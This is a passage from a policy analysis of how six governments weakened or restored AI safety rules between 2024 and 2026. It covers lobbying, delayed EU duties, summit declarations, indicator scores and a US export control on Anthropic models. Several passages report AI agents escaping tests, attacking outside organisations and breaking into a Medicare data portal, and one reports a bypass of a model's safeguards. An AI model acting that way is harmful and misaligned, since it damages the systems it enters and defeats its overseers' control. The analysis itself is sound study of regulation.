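| DigitalEurope: start high-risk duties at least 12 months after standards are ready | Start tied to standards or other support, with latest possible dates | Fixed dates, 12 to 16 months later than planned |
| Dot Europe: no registration of systems whose providers show they are not high-risk | Registration dropped | Registration kept, with a shorter form |
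| Meta: pause the Act's implementation and enforcement | High-risk duties and some smaller ones delayed | Same |

The registration proposal is the best evidence of influence, because the missing standards do not explain why the Commission made it. The campaign groups also found that Meta had met members of far-right parties in Parliament 38 times in the current term, compared with once in the previous one, but Meta did not get the pause it wanted.

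The similar wording on the delay is weaker evidence. Draghi and the Czech and Swedish governments had also asked for a delay, and the standards were late. The two groups campaign against corporate influence and chose which passages to compare, so the matches show agreement rather than cause. The groups blame insurers as well as large technology companies, and concluded that insurers' lobbying was decisive in the proposal to weaken the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

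Lobbying alone also does not easily explain why the EU kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, since these fall on some of the companies with the largest lobbying budgets. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* partly explains this by reporting that negotiators had already weakened most of the binding duties on such models in December 2023. Developers may therefore have won their main concessions before the Act became law, and further ones while experts were drafting the code. The delay to the high-risk duties also helped European banks and manufacturers, whose chief executives had asked for it in July 2025.

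### Late standards and fading alarm

Missing standards explain the EU's delay better than any other explanation does. If they were the reason for loosening the rules, only the duties that depended on them should have changed, and the change should have come shortly before the deadline. Missing standards cannot explain why the Commission gave up its liability proposal, why the EU narrowed other duties, or why it exempted systems launched before the new deadline.

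Declining worry about catastrophe is another possible explanation, but it doesn't fit well with what governments cut or delayed. If worry had declined, work on severe risks should have suffered most, but work on other harms tended to suffer more. Britain's institute kept testing for weapons and loss of control and dropped bias, a harm that was already occurring. The EU kept its rules on catastrophic risk and delayed those on hiring and credit. Declining worry may still explain why the Paris declaration left out severe risks, since none of the catastrophes discussed at Bletchley had happened by early 2025.

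The return to safety in 2026 fits better. After AI agents broke into real computer systems, Britain, Canada and Japan all proposed new safety measures within a few months.

### Australia as an outside test

Australia changed course in much the same way, although it had no AI law and was not waiting for technical standards. Its Labor government had planned ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. On 13 December 2024, five weeks before Trump took office, the government ordered five inquiries into ways to raise productivity. It noted in the order that productivity growth in the decade to 2020 had been the slowest in 60 years.

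The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, ran the inquiries. In August 2025 it recommended pausing work on the guardrails and estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade (Information Age, *AI laws should be a last resort*). Ministers put the guardrails on hold that December (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). They chose to rely on existing laws and set up an AI Safety Institute (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*). A week later, the Commission recommended AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort" (Productivity Commission, 2025, *Harnessing data and digital technology*).

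Weak growth explains this sequence well, but American pressure does not, because Australia banned under-16s from social media despite the US government's anger. Lobbying may have helped, since Johnson wrote that the government had given business what it wanted. But ministers refused to let OpenAI and Anthropic bypass copyright law to train their models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

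According to *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026), by July 2026 some members of Australia's governing party wanted few rules, with legal exemptions to attract frontier developers, while others wanted to contain AI. That month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced new AI laws, mainly about the energy, water and land that data centres use (Prime Minister of Australia, *Meeting of National Cabinet*, 2026).

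In September OpenAI told the Australian government that in June one of its agents had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It sent the warning to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November ministers announced a much stricter plan, with mandatory reporting of security breaches, independent tests of frontier models and a new regulator able to impose "significant penalties".

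They also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One was to consider criminal law reforms, such as an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

The breach affected the scope of Australia's planned regulation more than the decision to regulate. Albanese called the direct effects minor, so the government was reacting to what the incident revealed rather than to the damage. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, thought ministers either did not expect an American backlash or had decided that public concern at home mattered more.

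### A ranking for each country

Any single cause leaves a large part of the record unexplained. Trump's return cannot explain Japan's choice in 2024. Neither weak growth nor lobbying can explain why the EU delayed rules for hiring tools but not for frontier models, and missing European standards do not explain what Britain and Canada did. The ranking below is based on a judgement about what each government would probably have done without each cause.

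| Government | Likely causes, strongest first | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Late standards; weak growth; business lobbying; US pressure | High for the first, low for the order of the last two |
| UK | Wish to stay close to Washington; dispute over copyright; weak growth | Low to moderate |
| South Korea | Ambition to lead in AI; unclear rules; US pressure | Moderate |
| Japan | Long preference for voluntary rules; low investment and use | High |
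| Canada | Political crisis for the lapse; then growth and reluctance to act alone | High for the lapse, moderate for the rest |
| Australia | Weak growth; business demands | Moderate |

If the standards had been ready on time, the Commission would have struggled to justify delaying the high-risk duties. It would probably still have tried to narrow some of them, because its simplification drive covered much more than AI.

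South Korea and Japan had made their main choices before Trump took office, so American pressure can have done little more than reinforce a preference they already had. Canada's new government could have reintroduced the AI rules, but Solomon openly said that one reason it didn't was his reluctance to act alone.

Britain is the hardest case to explain. The evidence that ministers delayed their AI bill to wait for Washington comes from press reports, and the government has never officially given that reason. The dispute over copyright could have delayed the bill even under a different American president. But it does not explain why ministers chose in 2025 to add copyright to a bill they had first planned only for the most powerful models.

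## How much changed in substance

In December 2026 the five allies had more binding AI law than at the end of 2024, but less than several of them had planned. In 2024, companies had no duties under an AI law in any of the five. Two years later, they had such duties in the EU and South Korea. But the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk AI, and neither Britain nor Canada had passed the AI law its government had wanted.

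### Six indicators

The six indicators below are meant to distinguish changes in substance from changes in wording, and readers can check them without guessing a government's motives. Each gets a score of "full", "partly" or nothing on a given date.

| Indicator | Full | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | An AI law tells companies to do, or not do, something specific | Companies have only a general duty, such as cooperating with officials |
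| Dates | An adopted AI law sets start dates for specific duties, and none has slipped | Legislators have postponed some of them |
| Penalties | An authority can penalise ordinary breaches of most duties in force | It can do so only for some duties or in serious cases |
| Powers | A public body can demand to test a model and can order it off the market | It can do only one of these |
| Resources | A public body has at least $50 million a year or 100 specialists for testing advanced AI and studying its risks | It has less, or the figures are not public |
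| Language | The year's main official texts name loss of control or AI-assisted weapons as risks to act on | They promise safe or trustworthy AI in general terms |

Three rules settle most doubtful cases. First, only adopted laws count, so a promised bill scores zero. Second, only laws written for AI count, which excludes privacy and product liability law. Third, each fact counts once, so if a duty applies but its fines are suspended, the duty gets a full score and the suspension lowers only the penalty score.

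| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Full: dates, language. Partly: resources | Full: duties, dates, language. Partly: penalties, resources | Full: duties, penalties, powers, language. Partly: dates, resources |
| UK | Full: resources, language | Full: resources, language | Full: resources, language |
| South Korea | Full: dates, language. Partly: resources | Full: dates. Partly: resources, language | Full: duties, dates. Partly: penalties, powers, resources, language |
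| Japan | Full: language. Partly: resources | Partly: duties, resources, language | Full: language. Partly: duties, resources |
| Canada | Full: language. Partly: resources | Partly: resources, language | Partly: resources, language |

Adding these up into a total would be a mistake because it would give a minister's speech the same weight as the power to recall a model.

### South Korea's row, step by step

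South Korea gets a full score for dates at the end of 2024 because its parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, five days before the year ended, to take effect in January 2026. It also gets a full score for language because it had co-hosted the Seoul summit, where ministers named loss of control as a severe risk. It gets a partial score for resources, since its safety institute had just opened and was probably small.

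A year later, none of the duties had taken effect. The ministry had announced a grace period for fines, but that affects penalties, not when the duties begin, so the rating for dates is still "full". The rating for language drops to "partly" because the ministry was now describing its approach as promotion before regulation.

The hardest scoring decision is for 2026, when duties such as labelling apply but ordinary breaches carry no fine. These are counted as full duties because the law already binds companies, though someone could reasonably say that a duty without a fine is only advice. The lack of a fine is counted under penalties, which are scored as "partly" in place because the ministry can still act on serious harm. Powers are also scored as "partly" in place, because the Act provides for orders to suspend a service but the ministry has put most orders on hold, and its investigations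 concern breaches rather than model testing.

If the ministry ends the grace period in January 2027, South Korea's penalties will get the full score, the same as the EU's. That score would overstate their strength. South Korea's highest fine is about $20,000, but the indicator records only whether an authority can impose a penalty, not whether the penalty is big enough to matter to a large company.

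### What the scores miss

The method's biggest weakness is that an index of laws doesn't record promises that a government makes and then drops, so Britain's row does not change at all. According to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on advanced AI, Kyle had said Labour would work to make companies' safety commitments mandatory. The government also promised to make the AI Security Institute a statutory body. Neither had happened by December 2026, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

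The method also does not count unfinished work. According to Westminster Brief, a British minister told MPs that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers to bring unregulated chatbots within the law's scope. Those powers do not yet impose a duty on anyone, and neither do the AI clause in the cyber bill or the government's other plans of October 2026.

Leaving out general laws matters most in South Korea, where Min expects meaningful oversight of AI to come from the data protection law and its well-established regulator rather than from the AI Basic Act.

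The score for resources is crude because governments publish few comparable figures. Britain passes in 2024 on CSIS's estimate of £50 million a year, but would fail on the lower figure from Araujo and colleagues. Canada's score stays the same, although the government promised its institute another C$50 million. Readers are most likely to disagree about the language score, since they have to choose which texts were the main ones. The EU keeps its full score in 2025 because its code of practice has a chapter on severe risks, though European leaders talked mostly about growth that year.

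### The network that dropped "safety" from its name

In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said the institutes aimed to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to propose solutions "in order to minimize harm". The network planned joint research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting results, and help for countries with less expertise.

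In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All ten members stayed, including the United States and the five allies, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's announcement of the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, does not contain the word "risk". Ministers presented testing as a way to build the trust needed for adoption.

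The members' discussions suggest some change in purpose as well as in name. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by Britain's AISI, reports agreement that evaluators should set clear objectives, publish their methods and state their uncertainty. It lists as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", accounts of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm.

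Suppose an AI model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly. A government can't learn much about danger from that score alone. Evaluators with a risk model would first ask which step usually defeats a novice trying to make a pathogen, then test whether the AI model helps with that step. That result would be much more useful for judging the danger. There is a fair case for keeping the question open, since some evaluations are not about risk, but risk was the reason the network existed in 2024.

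The technical work has continued, and it is useful for safety whatever the network is called. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network presented its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute published advice on what evaluators should keep secret, such as test data on chemical and biological weapons. The members planned to work on AI agents next.

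### The American institute's two new names

The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, six months before the network was renamed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would still test models under voluntary agreements. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task no safety institute had had before. This meant opposing some laws of allies that had treated it as a partner in testing.

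Observers disagreed about how much this meant. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) argued that "language is never neutral" in governing AI, and saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

For about a year the evidence favoured MacKenzie. A taskforce of defence, energy, health and intelligence experts that tests models for national security risks kept growing until at least May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But by November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House,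 according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's institute had. In 2024 CSIS had described roughly that amount as typical for safety institutes, so nobody could have seen the decline from the budget alone. It is also unclear whether the new priorities caused the decline, because the centre lost two directors in a few months, and some people thought that working closer to the president could bring it more influence and funding.

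### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not contain the word "safety". Eighty-seven countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed it, including all five allies, the United States and China.

The passage closest to AI safety is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also welcome a "voluntary and non-binding" shared library of testing tools and benchmarks. They do not mention weapons, loss of control or the risk thresholds that ministers had promised to work on in Seoul. Unlike the Paris declaration, the text does not praise the earlier safety summits.

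India's government delayed the text by a day to attract more signatories, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took American support as a sign that the AI industry approved of it. But with so many governments involved, the text was likely to be vague regardless of what the industry wanted.

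The Indian government also announced two voluntary commitments by AI companies, which Fortune (2026) called safety commitments. The first is only loosely about safety. Under it, companies would help inform policy by gathering evidence on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit in India*. In Seoul, companies had promised not to release a model if they could not control its risks.

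### The case that it was mostly talk

The New Delhi declaration came six months after the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect and four weeks after South Korea's law did. Official language on safety was therefore at its weakest just as binding rules were spreading, which makes the summits a poor guide to the direction of the law.

EU officials now have powers that nobody had in 2024, such as fining a developer or ordering a model off the market. Even the law that delayed the high-risk duties gave the AI Office a larger role. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will receive serious-incident reports directly from the companies it alone supervises, and can recover some of its enforcement costs from those that break the rules.

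A weakness of this reading is that nearly all the new law in force in 2026 had been passed by December 2024. Legislators in Brussels and Seoul had already set the dates, so the duties took effect without any further decision. This shows that governments did not repeal what they had passed, but it is weaker evidence of what they still wanted. The best answer to this objection is that legislators chose not to delay the EU's duties for general-purpose models when they amended the AI Act in 2026.

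### The case that delay is substance

Hiring software launched before December 2027 may be permanently exempt from the EU's high-risk duties, so the delay could have a lasting effect on people who apply for jobs that year. Canadians and Britons have also lost out, but their loss is harder to see because the laws they would have had were never passed.

Powers can also exist without having much effect. By late November the European Commission had used only the mildest of its new powers over general-purpose models, the right to ask questions. If companies come to believe it will never go further, they have less reason to comply, but four months is too short a time to conclude that it won't.

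The claim that language steers budgets and enforcement is harder to prove. If it were true in general, funding for the institutes should have fallen as officials shifted their language from safety to growth, and mostly it did not. Britain's institute remained the best funded after ministers removed "safety" from its name, and Canada increased its institute's funding in a strategy devoted largely to growth. But the change in language did predict which subjects officials would drop. Britain's institute dropped its work on bias, as announced, and the renamed network began to question whether evaluations need a theory of harm.

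Political language may matter most where no law sets out an institution's duties. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the British institute as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. A change in ministers' stated priorities can quickly affect its work. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal duties that still apply when politicians shift their emphasis to growth.

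The turn from safety to growth was mostly a change in rhetoric for frontier models in the EU. It had real consequences for AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions, and for the laws that Britain and Canada never passed.

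## Had putting safety first become untenable?

People who call a safety-first policy "untenable" can mean that it slows growth too much, that no government can win support for it, or that it cannot work because the developers are abroad. By December 2026, the evidence for the first claim was still weak, and the second had largely proved wrong. The third claim is harder to dismiss. The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, relied on it that month when he rejected an AI law, and Canada's AI minister had made a similar argument in 2025.

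### What safety rules cost

The known costs of AI safety rules are far too small to make them unaffordable. The European Commission expected its amendments to the AI Act to save at most €433 million, less than one euro per person in the EU. The duties for high-risk systems, which have not taken effect, could still prove unaffordable.

Safety work might even earn money. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought Britain could lead the world in exporting AI assurance. That hope depends on customers or governments demanding that AI systems be tested.

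A company that depends on one AI model could lose more in a month without it than it spends on complying with safety rules in a year. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that British companies that build products on American models would fall a step behind if the US often blocked access. The economic claim is therefore only as strong as the argument that a country regulating alone would lose access to the best foreign models.

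### How the incidents changed the politics

In early 2025 it was plausible that safety rules could no longer win political support. A minister who proposed strict duties would have had to fight Washington and much of the industry to guard against disasters that had not happened.

That changed in 2026 after AI agents escaped from tests, attacked outside organisations and reportedly tried to break into government systems. Loss of control had been a forecast in a scientific report, but now there were victims who could ask ministers what they were doing about it. Breese also describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the idea of superintelligence to a wide public. But she found British legislators torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm AI was already causing, such as a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting.

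Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further than his ministers had in October, telling a committee of MPs on 30 November that humans must stay in control of AI, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The day before, the AI Security Institute had written to warn him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The institute believed AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, though it remained "highly uncertain".

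Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may have come from organisations becoming more alert, but it still gave him a reason to act. He said even people in the leading AI companies had told him that governments needed to intervene.

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. This is weaker evidence of support for safety rules than the British debate, because people who vote against data centres do not necessarily want tests for frontier models.

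Support for safety had therefore returned within about a year and a half of the Paris summit, which makes it hard to argue that the policy had become politically impossible. But public concern does not always lead to legislation. Burnham presented his principles as the start of a conversation, and six days later Reynolds spoke against legislating.

### Reynolds's case against a British law

In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, Reynolds said Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it took a legal step against the risks of frontier AI. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counterproductive, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying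 in an interview that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away.

The full argument starts from the fact that most leading developers are in the United States or China, and Britain is a small part of their market. Having to submit models for testing would take time and money, and developers could avoid this by launching in Britain later or not at all. British businesses would then go without the model, while criminals abroad could still use it against British targets. Reynolds, who saw the race to build AI largely as a competition between the US and China, said that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

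This argument concerns safety as well as growth, because the government needs access to models to learn how dangerous they are. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that officials feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. The institute found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, and defenders want to know about such results before attackers do.

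Companies voluntarily let the institute test their models, and may show it more than a law would require. If the same information could lead to a fine, their lawyers might tell them to hand over only the legal minimum. Ministers could reduce this risk by starting with a duty to report serious incidents, which does not require access to models before release.

Reynolds's argument is too broad, because almost any legal duty could make a developer hesitate, including those in Britain's existing privacy and copyright laws. To decide whether a law is worth the risk, ministers would need to estimate how likely it is to make developers leave. Reynolds's government had also been less cautious in October, when it tabled a clause that, according to Smith, would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

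### Rules for AI sold in Britain

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries do this with many imports. Britain can keep unsafe foreign cars off its roads, for example, even though it cannot tell a foreign carmaker how to run its factory.

Byrne's committee had accepted that most developers of the most advanced models are outside Britain's jurisdiction. His reply avoids that problem for products foreign companies want to sell to British customers, but it does much less about other dangers.

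| Situation | What a British law could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer sells a model in Britain | Require tests and incident reports as a condition of sale | Make the developer stay in the market |
| A British business runs an open-weight model from abroad | Set rules for the business | Recall the model |
| A model escapes from a test in a foreign laboratory | Require a report, if the developer also sells in Britain | Reliably prevent the escape |
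| A criminal abroad uses a model to attack British computers | Make essential services improve their defences | Stop the developer from supplying the criminal |

Open-weight models are a growing regulatory gap. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expected cheap Chinese ones to spread quickly around the world. Britain could regulate the businesses that use them, but those businesses often can't easily find or fix flaws. The Joint Committee on Human Rights already thought that large developers could too easily pass liability to the companies that deploy their systems. A law enforceable only against British users would likewise place responsibility on them rather than on the developers.

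The danger Byrne raised with Burnham, that companies might use AI to improve AI without human involvement, is even harder for Britain to regulate. A developer could do this in California for months before it had anything to sell. Parliament could require the developer to provide evidence about its internal safeguards before selling in Britain, but a company that thought it was close to a breakthrough might give up the British market for a while.

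National rules are ineffective against some of the most serious risks, but they can work for products on sale. Their limits do not justify leaving those products unregulated, because a law can be worth having even if it addresses only some of the dangers.

### Whether developers have left Europe

The EU is the best place to test whether AI law reduces access to models, because its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. If AI law drives developers away, they should have withheld or delayed more models there than in Britain, which has no such law.

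They have, though the difference is modest. In the research Smith cites, the figure is 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. If the UK's figure shows what would have happened in the EU without its special rules, the AI Act could explain at most four releases in every 100. Some of those may be due to the Digital Markets Act, which the UK does not have either.

Individual cases also need careful interpretation. The EU had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, but the company had tightly limited access because of cybersecurity fears. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5. Most leading developers also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice.

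This evidence has a serious limit, because by late November 2026 the Commission had not gone beyond asking questions. A company might accept a law that has little effect on it and leave when the first large fine arrives. The European record shows that developers will tolerate binding duties with light enforcement, but not that they would accept a British law that let officials block a release.

Such a law would also create less work for developers now than it would have in 2024. A company that has already evaluated a model for the EU could give Britain the same documents. Anthropic asked for this kind of mutual recognition in Japan, though Google opposed any duties before release. The work added by another national law depends on how much it differs from the laws developers already follow.

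### The export control on Mythos 5

Allies lost access to frontier models in 2026 because of a US government order, not their own AI laws. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released widely that week. The order was the government's biggest step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

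The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure it complied, the company switched off both models for everyone. The government's letter did not describe its security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which this method revealed a few minor, known software weaknesses, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass.

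The US relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it released Mythos to some American companies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Most foreign users had been without the models for almost three weeks.

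Britain had done nearly everything the access argument recommends. It had no AI law, and its institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Britain lost access anyway. A government that gives up regulation to keep its access may therefore gain very little, since Washington can still withdraw the models for its own reasons.

But the episode also helps Reynolds, because it showed how quickly a country can lose models its companies use, and that the decision to withdraw them may rest with the US government as well as the developer. A minister who has just seen that happen has good reason not to give Washington another excuse to cut off access.

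On balance, the export control weakens the case against an AI law. Reynolds's argument assumes that a country can protect its access by not regulating, and that did not work in June. A law might still make future cut-offs more likely, but no law has yet caused a loss of access on the scale of June's.

Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected to an unexplained order on a Friday afternoon. Ten days earlier, Trump had set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release. For developers, a law with known tests and deadlines could be less disruptive than this mixture of voluntary checks and sudden bans.

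### South Korea's reaction

In South Korea the control strengthened the case for domestic models. Two days after the order, the news agency Yonhap reported that the control had cast doubt on the country's part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme based on Mythos. The government was still checking the facts and discussing a response. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for South Korea to develop its own foundation model and to use its position in the chip industry as leverage.

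Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chair of the presidential AI strategy council, said at the end of August that such controls could return at any time. He warned that unequal access to leading models could create gaps between countries' capabilities, and wanted South Korea to keep the ability to build frontier models itself (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). But he wanted to review whether the state's foundation model project was still viable, because critics doubted that its models could compete with the best foreign ones.

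Ha proposed building better domestic models and approving data centres faster. These measures would make South Korea less dependent on the US without requiring weaker safety rules. But they are slow and expensive, and a country that succeeded would have a leading developer of its own to protect, which could make its ministers less willing to regulate.

### Proposals for joint rules

If a country cannot safely regulate alone, the obvious answer is to regulate with others. By December 2026 several governments were trying this, but none had persuaded the United States to accept binding limits.

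The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the US midterm elections, hoping that a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies would make one easier to reach. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity in working with the new Congress, though she expected it to take time. The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk. The election did not remove the main obstacle, because although Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, Trump can veto bills and his administration conducts foreign policy.

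Britain's main opportunity is its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham planned to take four principles to the summit in Miami where Britain takes over the presidency:

- **Control:** people must be able to tell when AI goes wrong, and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers should share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.
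- **AI for good:** developers should keep powerful models in the hands of people who will use them well.

He called this the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". The first three principles resemble the recommendations of Byrne's committee and could easily become legal duties. The fourth is much vaguer and could conflict with open-weight releases, since a developer cannot choose who downloads a public model. The G20 includes both the US and China, so an agreement there would cover most leading developers, but either country could block it.

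France took a quicker route with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

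The Paris Call was still a change from the February 2025 Paris summit, whose declaration did not mention testing. But the Call's signatories promised less than companies had in Seoul, where the companies agreed to set risk thresholds. Canada's proposed technology stability board would be more ambitious, though it also needs American cooperation.

### A route to rules or a reason to wait

Regulating AI only jointly with other countries can be a sound principle. A country that regulates alone risks losing access to AI models, but developers can hardly abandon the combined market of several countries. The EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada have about 735 million inhabitants, more than twice as many as the United States. They could accept each other's test results or ask developers for the same incident reports without a treaty with the United States and China.

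Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is therefore less relevant than it sounds. The EU and South Korea already have binding rules, and Japan and Australia are preparing stricter ones. Britain would be joining them, and they have already taken much of the risk of going first. A joint approach without the US could still provoke tariffs or another export control, but Washington would find it harder to punish five partners than one.

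The principle of acting with other countries becomes an excuse for waiting if it has no deadline and applies to everything. Without foreign agreement, Parliament could protect whistleblowers in Britain, make it easier for people harmed by AI to get compensation, or set rules for how public bodies use AI, with little risk that a developer would withdraw a model. But there is a strong case for acting with other countries on a power to stop a model's release.

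A government that is serious about joint rules can also prepare for them by passing a law whose strictest duties start only when a certain number of partners have adopted equivalent ones, or by setting a date after which it will act with whichever partners are ready. As of early December 2026, Britain had announced neither step. Rapid incident reporting would be the easiest duty to start with, because Burnham has already endorsed it and the EU requires it of many of the same companies.
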